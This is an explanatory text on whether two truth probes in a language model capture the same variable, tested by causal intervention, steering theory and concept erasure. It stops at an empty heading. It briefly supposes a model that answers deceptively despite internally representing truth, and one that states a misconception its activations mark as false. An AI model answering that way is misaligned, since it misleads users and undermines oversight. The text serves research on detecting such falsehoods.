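# Testing by causal intervention whether two truth probes capture the same variable

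## Truth probes and what it means for two of them to be the same

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes while processing a statement to predict whether the statement is true. Researchers build such probes because a model's output can conflict with information in its internal state, such as when a chatbot outputs a common misconception even though its internal state carries the information that the claim is false. Different training methods produce different probes, and so can repeated runs of one method. Two probes may therefore pick out the same variable inside the model or two different ones. One way to find out is to change the model's internal state along each probe's direction while the model runs and compare the effects on its outputs.

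### Activations and linear probes

Given the sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada.", a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, splits the text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each token position, every layer reads the running sum of what earlier layers have computed and adds its own contribution. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its vector at one layer and one position is called an activation. In Llama-3.3-70B, each activation contains 8,192 numbers. Because information flows from earlier tokens to later ones, the activation at the full stop can carry information about the whole sentence, including that it is false.

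The Chicago sentence comes from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). Marks and Tegmark had LLaMA-2-13B label the sentence TRUE or FALSE, and replaced one activation at a time with the activation the model computes when the sentence has "Toronto" instead of "Chicago". Replacements over the sentence's last word and full stop were among the few that shifted the answer towards TRUE. Their probes for that model therefore read the layer 15 activation at the full stop.

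A linear probe turns an activation $x$ into a probability by

$$p(x)=\sigma(w\cdot x+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $w$ is a vector of weights and $b$ a constant. Only the component of $x$ along $w$ affects the result. The probe's direction is the unit vector $\hat w=w/\lVert w\rVert$, and $\hat w\cdot x$ is the activation's value along it. A good truth probe returns a number near 0 for the Chicago sentence and near 1 for the Toronto one.

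### Three ways to find a direction

The logistic probe needs activations $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ (1 for true, 0 for false). Training picks the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i\big[y_i\log p(x_i)+(1-y_i)\log(1-p(x_i))\big].$$

This measures how well the probe classifies and nothing else.

The difference-of-means probe (also called a mass-mean probe) involves no fitting at all. With $\mu^+$ the mean activation of the true statements and $\mu^-$ that of the false ones,

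$$w=\mu^+-\mu^-.$$

Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions even on identical data. Marks and Tegmark explain this with a model that represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, where the two are not at right angles. Variation in the unrelated feature then changes the value along the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts $w$ to cancel this effect, which improves classification but moves the probe away from the truth direction. The difference of means averages out the unrelated feature, so it keeps the truth direction. To classify new data of the same kind, Marks and Tegmark do tilt the difference of means, replacing $w$ with $\Sigma^{-1}w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within the two classes. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses both versions, the raw difference to trace which computations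 feed the probe and the corrected one only to measure accuracy.

Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, works without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, start from yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and append each answer in turn, which gives a pair of activations $x^+$ (for "Yes") and $x^-$ (for "No"). From each they subtract the mean of its own group, because the most obvious difference within a pair is otherwise the final word. Then they look for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise the average over all pairs of

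$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term pushes the two probabilities to sum to one, and the second rules out the trivial solution of one half for each. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so for evaluation Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels.

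### Why a search without labels returns several candidates

Burns and colleagues ran the optimisation ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. But a low loss does not show that a probe has found truth, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For any yes-or-no property $h$ of the questions, a probe with $p(x^+)=h$ and $p(x^-)=1-h$ makes both terms of the loss zero, because the two probabilities sum to one and one of them is zero. The theorem does not establish whether a linear probe can express a particular $h$, or whether training would find it.

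Their experiments show that it sometimes does. They asked the model Chinchilla-70B to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed" at random. Many CCS runs then sorted the prompts perfectly by the final word, and their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Other runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting weights, did not find the word. In a less artificial version, the prompt described the general views of a character called Alice. On the questions those views affected, almost half the probes learned to predict Alice's opinion.

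So two runs of one method can find two different variables. Their results can also differ because of poor optimisation. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, trained CCS from 30 random seeds on Llama-2-7B and got accuracies that still varied after a thousand steps. A variant of the method with a different loss had converged to identical scores by then. The variation looks more like poor optimisation than thirty variables in the model, but accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two explanations. Labels rule out some directions but do not pick out a single one, since many mutually perpendicular directions can classify well.

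### Three senses of sameness

Two probes might be "the same" because they give the same labels, because their directions are close, or because intervening on the model through either one has the same effects. None of these implies another, as examples with two-dimensional activations show. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine $\hat w_A\cdot\hat w_B$, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

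Suppose a model's activations have two coordinates, both equal to $+1$ on true statements and $-1$ on false ones. Probe A reads the first coordinate and probe B reads the second, so they agree on every statement even though the cosine between their directions is 0. If the model's later layers read only the first coordinate, its answer changes when we change the activation along A's direction but not along B's.

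The geometrical part of this has been observed in real models. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained one probe on statements true or false by definition ("A triangle has three sides") and another on empirical ones ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level"). The definitional probe separated true from false empirical statements almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99 (the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one). Yet the cosine between the two probes' directions was near zero, as it was for most pairs of domains in the study.

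The directions $(0.995,\,0.1)$ and $(0.995,\,-0.1)$ have a cosine of 0.98, but probes that use them can disagree about every statement. This happens if the first coordinate is zero on every statement and the second is $+1$ on true statements and $-1$ on false ones. If the model's answer depends on the second coordinate, pushing the activation along one direction makes TRUE more likely and pushing it along the other makes TRUE less likely.

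The culprit is a coordinate that dominates the directions and never varies in the data. To correct for this, Ying and colleagues weight the cosine by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test activations:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

In the toy case this gives $-1$, which is correct for the labels. Across their pairs of datasets, it accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. But the formula uses only the two probes and the data, and ignores what later layers do with the activation. It is therefore best treated as a measure of agreement in labels, and it cannot replace an intervention.

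*Same consequences.* Finally, suppose the first coordinate carries truth, the second carries something unrelated, such as whether the wording sounds confident, and the later layers add the two to get the answer. Adding one unit along either direction then has exactly the same effect on the output, even though the directions are perpendicular and, if the two properties are independent, their labels disagree on half of the statements.

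This last case shows that adding equal amounts is too weak a test, and that setting a value is stricter. On a false statement in confident wording, setting the first coordinate to $+1$ raises the sum by two, while setting the second to $+1$ changes nothing because it was already $+1$. Two directions that the later layers ignore would still pass the stricter test, because setting either one has no effect.

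### Encoded and used

A variable is *encoded* if a probe can read it from the activations. A direction is *used* if its value affects what the model later computes or outputs. In the first toy case, truth is encoded, and A's direction is used but B's is not, even though B classifies perfectly.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compares two probes on a network that predicts sequences from a hidden Markov model (a random process with unobserved states). The first, fitted by ordinary least squares, recovered the probabilities of the hidden states almost perfectly, but changing the activation along its directions had no effect on the output. The second, fitted with a penalty on large weights, had more than ten times the error, but changing the activation along its directions changed the output mostly as predicted. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes a truth probe on the model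 Minerva-7B that distinguished true from false premises with an accuracy of 0.77. Removing what the probe had found altered the generated text in only three cases, no more than a control edit based on an unrelated token.

Is a direction like that a truth direction? Authors differ. On one view decoding is all there is to it. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) identifies the truth direction with the normal vector of a hyperplane that separates true from false statements, and Ying and colleagues define truth directions "solely based on encoding". There is a practical case for this. Someone who wants to monitor a model for falsehoods needs a reliable reading, and whether the model itself relies on the same direction may not matter. (The direction that worked across all of Ying and colleagues' domains was in fact a poor one to steer with.)

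The rival view comes out of the philosophy of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards that an internal representation should meet before anyone calls it belief-like, each of them a matter of degree:

- *Accuracy*: the readings are mostly right on questions where one expects the model to have the right answer.
- *Coherence*: the readings respect logic, so that a statement and its negation get opposite values and a paraphrase gets the same one.
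- *Uniformity*: one way of decoding works across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers.
- *Use*: the model tends to use the representation, in a role appropriate to belief, in determining its output.

They argue that accuracy is not enough because test sets can contain only settled, uncontroversial facts, and on such facts truth coincides with other properties, such as "true and easily verifiable online". In their earlier work, adding negated sentences to one dataset cut the accuracy of an existing type of probe from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Requiring coherence does not separate truth from these other properties either, because "most Westerners believe this" is coherent enough to pass the CCS test. The standard of use adds a different kind of evidence, obtained by changing the representation and observing the model's behaviour.

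This standard is also the hardest to check, as Herrmann and Levinstein concede. The effect of editing grammatical number is easy to predict. If the representation of "People" is changed from plural to singular, the model should favour "is" over "are". Editing a representation of truth has no such fixed effect on the output, because a system that answers honestly and one that answers deceptively could both rely on that representation and give opposite answers. An intervention that changes nothing on one task is therefore weak evidence that the model never uses the direction.

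### The causal criterion

The working criterion for sameness belongs with the second view: two probes capture the same variable if setting it to the same value through either one changes the outputs alike, over many inputs and several kinds of output. To set the value along a direction $\hat w$ to $v$, one replaces the activation $x$ by

$$x'=x+(v-\hat w\cdot x)\,\hat w,$$

which leaves everything perpendicular to $\hat w$ untouched. "The same value" needs a common scale, since two probes may stretch their readings differently. An obvious choice is to fix $v$ for each probe from the data, for instance at its average over true statements.

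The test then compares changes in an output contrast, usually the log odds of one answer over another, such as $\log P(\text{TRUE})-\log P(\text{FALSE})$. Let $\Delta^A_k(s,v)$ be the change in contrast $k$ on input $s$ when the value along A's direction is set to $v$. Two probes meet the criterion if $\Delta^A_k(s,v)\approx\Delta^B_k(s,v)$ across the whole range of inputs, values and contrasts, and the changes are not all zero. The second condition excludes directions that match only because neither affects the output. A direction's effect profile is the full list of these changes.

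Several contrasts are necessary because a direction that merely promotes the word "TRUE" could have the same effect as a real truth direction on every true-or-false question, but its effects should differ on other questions. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and then asking the model what to take out in the rain. If the model uses the direction as a belief, its advice should get worse, and it might suggest a newspaper instead of an umbrella. The output can also be internal to the model. Schouten and colleagues shifted the representation of a premise and measured whether the probe's reading of a later, related sentence shifted too.

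Whether two probes capture the same variable matters a good deal when nobody has trusted labels. CCS was meant for this situation, where human raters cannot check the answers to the questions. If one probe tracks the facts and another tracks Alice's opinion, they will disagree on exactly the questions that matter, and choosing between them takes trusted labels or some other outside knowledge. If both capture the same variable, either will do, and any differences between their labels come from errors in reading that variable. Showing that the variable is shared does not show that it is truth, since two probes that both track Alice's opinion would also pass the test.

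## What theory predicts when one acts along a probe's direction

To apply the causal criterion, an experimenter changes the activation along each probe's direction and compares the effects on the outputs. Calculus predicts that, for small changes, the effect on an output equals the distance the activation moves times the output's sensitivity to movement in that direction. The experimenter therefore cannot tell two probes apart using a single output, and moving the activation along their directions can have different effects even if both probes detect truth well.

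### The effect of a small change

Let $z$ be an output contrast, for example $\log P(\text{TRUE})-\log P(\text{FALSE})$, and let $x$ be the activation at the place where the experimenter intervenes. The rest of the network turns $x$ into $z$. The gradient $g$ of $z$ with respect to $x$ is a vector that lists how fast $z$ rises with each entry of $x$. If the experimenter adds a small vector $\delta$ to the activation, then

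$$z(x+\delta)-z(x)\approx g\cdot\delta.$$

This holds "to first order", which means that it neglects terms containing products of two or more entries of $\delta$. The interventions differ only in the vector they add. For a unit direction $d$:

| Intervention | Vector added to $x$ | First-order effect on $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with strength $a$ | $a\,d$ | $a\,(g\cdot d)$ |
| Directional ablation to zero | $-(d\cdot x)\,d$ | $-(d\cdot x)(g\cdot d)$ |
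| Interchange with a source input | $(d\cdot\Delta)\,d$ | $(d\cdot\Delta)(g\cdot d)$ |

An interchange intervention runs the model on one input (the base) but replaces its value along $d$ with the value from a run on another input (the source). $\Delta$ is the source activation minus the base activation. Ablation and interchange both set the value along $d$ to a number $v$, so the formula $(v-d\cdot x)(g\cdot d)$ covers both, where $v$ is 0 for ablation and the source's value along $d$ for interchange.

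The factor $g\cdot d$ is the same in every row. It depends on what the later layers do with the activation, and it is zero if they don't use the direction. The other factor is a distance, which the experimenter chooses in steering but which depends on the inputs in ablation and interchange. An effect of zero is therefore ambiguous, because either factor could be zero. Ablation does nothing to an activation whose value along $d$ is already zero, even if the model uses that direction, and a swap between two true statements barely moves the activation along a truth direction.

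### Why one output is not enough

Suppose $g=(1,0)$. The unit directions $(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $(0.6,\,-0.8)$ have a cosine of $-0.28$, but a unit step along either one raises $z$ by 0.6. Steering along any two directions with equal $g\cdot d$ has the same first-order effect on $z$. In a model with 8,192 numbers per activation, the unit directions that share one value of $g\cdot d$ form a family with 8,190 free parameters, so a match on one output is very weak evidence that two directions are the same.

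A second output with gradient $(0,1)$ distinguishes the pair, since the steps change it by $+0.8$ and $-0.8$. With several outputs, the only undetected differences between $d_A$ and $d_B$ are those perpendicular to every gradient.

Interchanges can also match because a higher sensitivity makes up for a shorter distance. Take $\Delta=(1,0)$ and $g=(1,1)$. A swap along $(1,0)$ covers a distance of 1 with a sensitivity of 1, so its effect is 1. A swap along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ covers a distance of only 0.71 but has a sensitivity of 1.41, so its effect is also 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that, to first order, a swap along the direction of the change and a swap along the direction of the gradient always have equal effects, however far apart the two directions are. Here too, a second output can distinguish the directions. If its gradient is $(1,-1)$, the two swaps have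 effects of 1 and 0.

When two probes are compared on one input, measuring more than a few dozen output contrasts probably adds little. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) measured how sensitive the whole next-token distribution is to moving the activation in each direction, in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In a given context, nearly all the sensitivity lay in a small subspace. The median effective dimension of this subspace was between 23 and 47, depending on the model, or about 1% of the activation's dimensions. Testing new inputs is more informative than adding contrasts, because the sensitive subspace changes with the context.

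The sign of an effect can change with the context too. In a study of 50 concepts, Shafran and Geva found that a direction that promoted its concept in one context could suppress it in another. Averaging over inputs can hide these reversals. Two probes with equal average effects may differ on most individual inputs, which is a good reason to compare their full effect profiles.

It also matters whether the output is a probability or a log odds. Shafran and Geva measured the total probability $q$ of a set of words associated with a concept, and showed that the first-order change in $q$ is a product of three factors:

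- *capacity*, the spread of the changes that the step causes in the model's raw scores for the possible next tokens;
- *responsiveness*, which equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$;
- *alignment*, the correlation between those changes and membership in the set.

Responsiveness depends on how probable the words already are, not on the direction. It is close to zero when they are almost certain or almost impossible, and in the experiments low responsiveness cut the effect by 95%. Two unrelated probes could then look alike because neither can do much to change a probability that is already near 0 or 1. The log odds of one token over another does not contain this factor, so it is safer for comparing probes.

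### Perpendicular parts add up

Let $d_1,\dots,d_n$ be perpendicular unit directions, as many as the activation has entries. Any change $\Delta$ is the sum of its components along them, so

$$g\cdot\Delta=\sum_j (d_j\cdot\Delta)(g\cdot d_j).$$

The left side is the first-order effect of whole-state patching, which replaces the entire activation with the source's. The right side is the sum of the effects of swapping one direction at a time. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove the same result for perpendicular parts of any dimension, however they are chosen. Because some terms can be negative, swapping one direction can have a larger effect than replacing the whole activation.

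If the directions of probes A and B are perpendicular, swapping along both at once should have the sum of their separate effects. If the directions are identical, the second swap adds nothing. In between, the directions share a component, and adding their separate effects counts it twice.

Two perpendicular directions can have additive effects even when both carry the same variable. Suppose a model writes truth into two coordinates, both $+1$ on true statements and $-1$ on false ones, and the later layers add the coordinates. A swap along either coordinate then has exactly half the effect of a swap along both, so the effects add.

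Additivity fails when later layers combine the parts other than by adding them. Let $z=x_1x_2$, with base activation $(0,0)$ and source activation $(1,1)$. Replacing the whole activation raises $z$ from 0 to 1. Replacing either coordinate alone leaves $z$ at 0, because the other coordinate is still zero. A model whose answer tracks truth only when the prompt asks for honesty would behave like this if the same activation encoded both the truth and the request for honesty.

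Tanyel and Ayvaz reduce the error by taking the gradient at the midpoint between the base and source activations, which is $(0.5,\,0.5)$ in this example. The formula then gives the correct effect for the whole activation, 1, but it predicts 0.5 for each coordinate where the true value is 0. In general, a swap that adds the vector $u$ changes the output by

$$g\cdot u+\tfrac12\,u^\top H(u-\Delta),$$

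up to terms of third order, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $z$ at the midpoint. For the whole activation $u=\Delta$ and the second term vanishes. For a part of it the term usually remains, so predictions for single directions are less reliable than predictions for whole states.

Shafran and Geva tested such approximations in real models by steering along 64 random directions at 14 strengths, from 0.3 to 128. They compared the predicted total size of the change in the output distribution with the observed size, and the two agreed closely. They did not check which tokens gained probability and which lost it, and a comparison of two probes depends on this.

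### Directions for reading and directions for acting

So far $d$ could be any direction. Training a logistic probe finds the weighted sum of the activation's entries that best predicts the label, and those weights give a particular $d$. To intervene, one needs the direction in which the activation moves when the truth of the statement changes. These two directions generally differ, as researchers who decode brain activity had noticed well before anyone probed language models for truth.

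*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives a simple example with two measurement channels. One records the brain signal of interest plus a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat. The other records only the disturbance. The best decoder subtracts the second channel from the first, so its weights are $(1,-1)$, and half of the weight is on a channel that contains no brain signal. When the brain signal changes, the recording moves along $(1,0)$.

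In a second example, the uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one because this raises the correlation between readout and label from 0.83 to 0.92. Haufe and colleagues warn that such weights are fine for a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate, but that a surgeon who used them to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. Intervening on a language model is closer to the surgeon's problem because it changes the system rather than only reading from it.

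Haufe and colleagues call the weights an extraction filter and the direction of movement an activation pattern, and they show how to get from one to the other. For a single readout $w\cdot x$, the pattern is

$$p=\frac{\Sigma w}{w^\top\Sigma w},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the data. Apart from its scale, $p$ lists the covariance of each entry of $x$ with the readout.

Marks and Tegmark proved a matching result for truth probes. If the activations of true and of false statements have Gaussian distributions with the same covariance $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$, logistic regression finds, given unlimited data, a direction proportional to

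$$\Sigma_{\text{within}}^{-1}(\mu^+-\mu^-).$$

The inverse covariance tilts the probe away from unrelated features. Applying Haufe and colleagues' formula to this logistic direction undoes the tilt and recovers $\mu^+-\mu^-$, up to scale. Under these assumptions, a logistic probe and a difference-of-means probe trained on the same statements are the filter and the pattern of one variable, so a low cosine between them is not evidence for two variables.

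Measurements on real models fit this picture, though they concern concepts other than truth, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations. Shafran and Geva found that, for steps of equal length, difference-of-means directions had 26.4% more capacity than the directions of linear probes. They then retrained the probes, allowing only directions to which the output is sensitive. Median steering performance improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while accuracy in detecting the concepts fell by only 3%. Evidently many directions detect a concept almost equally well, and nothing in ordinary probe training favors the ones that steer well.

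### A worked example

A model with two-dimensional activations makes the consequences exact. Let

$$x=t\,(1,\,0)+f\,(0.6,\,0.8),$$

where $t$ is $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, and $f$ is an unrelated feature, say how formal the wording is. It averages zero on true and on false statements alike. The mean activations are then $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, so the difference-of-means probe, A, has direction $d_A=(1,0)$. Its reading is $d_A\cdot x=t+0.6f$, which formality distorts. The direction $d_B=(0.8,\,-0.6)$ is perpendicular to $(0.6,\,0.8)$, so probe B reads $0.8t$, with no trace of $f$. A logistic probe trained on enough data of this kind would end up close to B.

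Before comparing effects, one has to decide how far to move along each direction. Unit steps are not comparable, because the two probes stretch truth differently. Marks and Tegmark scale each step so that, according to the probe itself, it turns the average false statement into the average true one. For a unit direction $d$ this calibrated step is

$$\big[d\cdot(\mu^+-\mu^-)\big]\,d.$$

Here $\mu^+-\mu^-=(2,0)$. Probe A's step is $(2,0)$ and probe B's is $1.6\,(0.8,\,-0.6)=(1.28,\,-0.96)$. In terms of the coordinates, truth is $t=x_1-0.75\,x_2$ and formality is $f=1.25\,x_2$. Both steps raise $t$ by 2 (for B, $1.28+0.72=2$). A's step does not change $f$, but B's lowers it by 1.2.

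| Output | Effect of A's step | Effect of B's step |
|---|---|---|
| $t$ | $+2$ | $+2$ |
| $f$ | $0$ | $-1.2$ |
| $t+f$ | $+2$ | $+0.8$ |
| $t-f$ | $+2$ | $+3.2$ |

Steps along the two probes' directions have the same effect on an output that depends only on truth. On any output that also depends on formality, their effects differ, and B's can be smaller or larger than A's. An experimenter would therefore conclude that the probes are the same after testing only true-or-false answers, but that they are different after testing only the style of the model's replies. B reads truth perfectly because its weights cancel formality, and for the same reason a step along those weights has to change formality.

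Probe A also has a weakness, which appears when an experimenter sets its reading to a chosen value instead of adding a step. Its average reading on true statements is 1, so suppose the experimenter sets a false statement's reading to 1. If $f=1$, the reading starts at $-0.4$, so the activation moves by 1.4 and $t$ ends at 0.4. If $f=-1$, the reading starts at $-1.6$, so the activation moves by 2.6 and $t$ ends at 1.6. The activation moves in the right direction, but the distance depends on formality. With probe B, $t$ always ends at exactly 1, and $f$ always drops by 1.2.

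The obvious remedy is to read with one vector and move along another. Any vector $p$ with $w\cdot p=1$ will do for setting a readout $w\cdot x$ to a value $v$:

$$x'=x+(v-w\cdot x)\,p.$$

Moving along the probe's own direction is the shortest way to do this, but it can also change variables other than $t$. The pattern of Haufe and colleagues also satisfies $w\cdot p=1$. For probe B, the pattern is $(1.25,\,0)$, so moving along it changes only $t$. B's calibrated step becomes $1.6\,(1.25,\,0)=(2,0)$, the same as A's.

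When two real probes have different effects, the experimenter can therefore repeat the intervention along their patterns. A difference-of-means direction is already a pattern, so it should stay as it is. If the difference in effects disappears, it came from the choice of reading direction, and the probes may well share a variable. If it persists, two variables become the more likely explanation.

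A pattern shows which variables vary together in the data, not which ones cause the others, and this limits the check. Suppose the true statements in the training set are also more formal, so that $f$ averages $+0.5$ on them and $-0.5$ on the false ones. The difference of means is then $(2.6,\,0.8)$, and a step along it raises formality by 1 along with truth. Converting B's weights produces the same direction, which also changes formality, even though B still reads truth perfectly. A dataset in which formality varies independently of truth helps.

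### What the covariance-weighted cosine measures

The cosine weighted by the data covariance, also called the Mahalanobis cosine, is the best available measure of whether two probes give the same labels because it equals the correlation between their readouts. Over a set of activations with covariance $\Sigma$, the readouts $w_A\cdot x$ and $w_B\cdot x$ have covariance $w_A^\top\Sigma w_B$ and variances $w_A^\top\Sigma w_A$ and $w_B^\top\Sigma w_B$. Their correlation is the covariance divided by the square roots of the two variances, which is the formula for the Mahalanobis cosine.

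In the worked example, with equal numbers of true and false statements and a variance of 1 for $f$, the correlation between the readings is 0.86 and the plain cosine is 0.8. If the variance of $f$ rises to 4, the correlation falls to 0.64, while the plain cosine remains 0.8.

This helps explain why Ying and colleagues could predict how well a probe transfers from its Mahalanobis cosine with a probe trained on the target dataset ($R^2 = 0.98$). A probe whose readings correlate with those of a good probe will sort the statements in much the same way. That alone does not explain why the relation is so close to linear.

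*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) relates a probe's AUROC on a target dataset to its Mahalanobis cosine with that dataset's own probe. The derivation assumes equal numbers of true and false statements and readings that are Gaussian within each class. Let $s$ be the gap between a probe's mean readings on the two classes, divided by the standard deviation within a class. The probe's AUROC is $\Phi(s/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the target dataset's own probe separates the classes very well, the Mahalanobis cosine is close to $s/\sqrt{4+s^2}$. Both are S-shaped functions of $s$ that level off at similar rates, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. For $s=1$ the cosine is 0.45 and the AUROC 0.76, and for $s=2$ they are 0.71 and 0.92.

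The relation held in every setting tested, across three models, several layers, and datasets on truthfulness, gender and general language tasks. Its $R^2$ was above 0.93 in these settings, compared with 0.06 to 0.72 for the plain cosine. The relation's $R^2$ fell to 0.79 when the reference was a difference-of-means probe. The theory predicts this drop, because the derivation assumes that the reference is the best possible probe for the target dataset, and a difference-of-means probe usually isn't.

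These results don't extend to the effects of an intervention, because the formula contains no gradient. Suppose every statement in a dataset has the same formality. Probes A and B then agree on every label, and their Mahalanobis cosine is exactly 1. B's step still lowers $f$ by 1.2 and changes every output that depends on formality. Because formality never varied in the dataset, a covariance estimated from it gives this change no weight. In their steering experiment, Ying and colleagues found a comparable gap between how well a direction reads truth and how steering along it affects answers. The direction that read truth well in every domain slightly lowered the log odds of correct answers, while most directions specific to one domain raised them.

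A measure of agreement in effects needs gradients where the Mahalanobis cosine has data. Let $\Gamma$ be the average of $gg^\top$ over many inputs and output contrasts. Then

$$\frac{d_A^\top\Gamma\,d_B}{\sqrt{d_A^\top\Gamma\,d_A}\,\sqrt{d_B^\top\Gamma\,d_B}}$$

equals 1 exactly when the first-order steering effects of the two directions are proportional across all those inputs and contrasts, with the same sign. Shafran and Geva's measure of capacity rests on a matrix of this kind, computed for one context at a time with all possible next tokens as outputs. They used it to gauge single directions, but it could equally serve to compare two. A value near 1 would still be only a prediction for small steps, which an experimenter would have to confirm by intervening.

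## Removing a direction: amnesic probing and concept erasure

If a model uses a direction, removing the activations' component along it should make the model worse at something. Researchers tested this on grammar before truth, and the grammar experiments produced the removal methods and controls needed to compare truth probes.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, studied BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They wanted to know whether it relies on grammatical properties, such as a word's part of speech, when it predicts words. Their procedure has four steps:

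1. Train a linear probe to check that the property can be read from the activations at all.
2. Remove directions from the activations until no linear probe does better than always guessing the commonest label.
3. Pass the edited activations to the rest of the model and measure how much worse it predicts words.
4. Run two controls. One removes equally many random directions, because almost any damage to an activation hurts performance. The other gives the property back, by attaching a vector that encodes the correct label and retraining the layers that follow. If accuracy returns, the missing property can account for the loss. If it doesn't, the edit destroyed something else as well.

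The table shows the results for BERT's last layer when the word to predict was visible in the input. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (fine) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
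| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity type | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe was 85% accurate at telling whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. But removing this information did not reduce the model's accuracy at predicting words, which rose by 0.2 points. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not detectably correlate with how much the property mattered for predicting words.

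The syntactic dependency result is much harder to interpret. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing the same number of random directions did nearly as much damage. Giving the labels back restored accuracy to only 74%, compared with 97% for coarse part of speech.

Elazar and colleagues also hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training. Removing phrase boundaries then lowered accuracy by about one point, slightly more than random removal did. The loss from removing coarse part of speech was very uneven, which an average over all words would not show. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions but only from 43% to 34% on nouns.

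### Three removal methods

Elazar and colleagues removed properties by iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which *Null It Out* (2020) introduced. INLP trains a linear classifier, removes its direction from the activations, trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats until classifiers fail to predict the property. One round is not enough, because several directions can each capture part of the property.

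Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, explain why INLP needs so many rounds. Its classifier, a support vector machine, places its boundary using only the examples nearest the gap between the classes. Removing the classifier's direction closes that gap, but a new classifier may still separate most of the examples. Their alternative, mean projection, removes the single direction $\mu^+-\mu^-$. On word vectors labelled by gender, one such projection achieved what took INLP 10 to 15. INLP's extra rounds also had side effects on the vectors, and adding random projections reproduced these effects.

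For a truth probe, mean projection is the same operation as ablating the direction of a difference-of-means probe. A short proof, which *LEACE* (2023) gives in a more general form, shows why one direction is enough. Suppose true and false statements have the same mean activation $\mu$. Take any linear score $w\cdot x+b$ and any loss $\ell$ that is convex in the score, such as the loss of logistic regression. For a convex function, the average of the values is at least the value at the average (Jensen's inequality). So for each label $y$,

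$$\mathbb E\big[\ell(w\cdot x+b,\,y)\mid y\big]\;\ge\;\ell\big(w\cdot\mathbb E[x\mid y]+b,\,y\big)=\ell(w\cdot\mu+b,\,y).$$

The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that returns the constant $w\cdot\mu+b$ for every input. Averaging over the labels shows that no linear probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant. Conversely, if no linear probe beats the best constant on the logistic loss, the class means are equal. Mean projection makes them equal by deleting the direction in which they differ.

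The theorem is about loss, and accuracy can still be high when there are outliers. Suppose a reading is $+1$ on 90% of true statements and $-9$ on the rest, and $-1$ on 90% of false statements and $+9$ on the rest. Both means are zero, so logistic regression does no better than a constant prediction, but a threshold at zero classifies 90% of the statements correctly.

The LEACE method (least-squares concept erasure) also makes the class means equal, but it changes the activations as little as possible, measured by the mean squared distance. With $\delta=\mu^+-\mu^-$, $\mu$ the overall mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance of all the activations, its formula for a two-valued label reduces to

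$$x'=x-\frac{w\cdot(x-\mu)}{w\cdot\delta}\,\delta,\qquad w=\Sigma^{-1}\delta.$$

LEACE therefore reads the activation along one vector and changes it along another, like the interventions along Haufe and colleagues' patterns. Take the model whose activations are $t(1,0)+f(0.6,0.8)$, with $t$ for truth and $f$ for formality. LEACE turns each activation into $f(0.6,0.8)$, which removes truth and leaves formality intact. Mean projection leaves $(0,\,0.8f)$, which removes truth but also part of the formality component.

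### How the methods compare in practice

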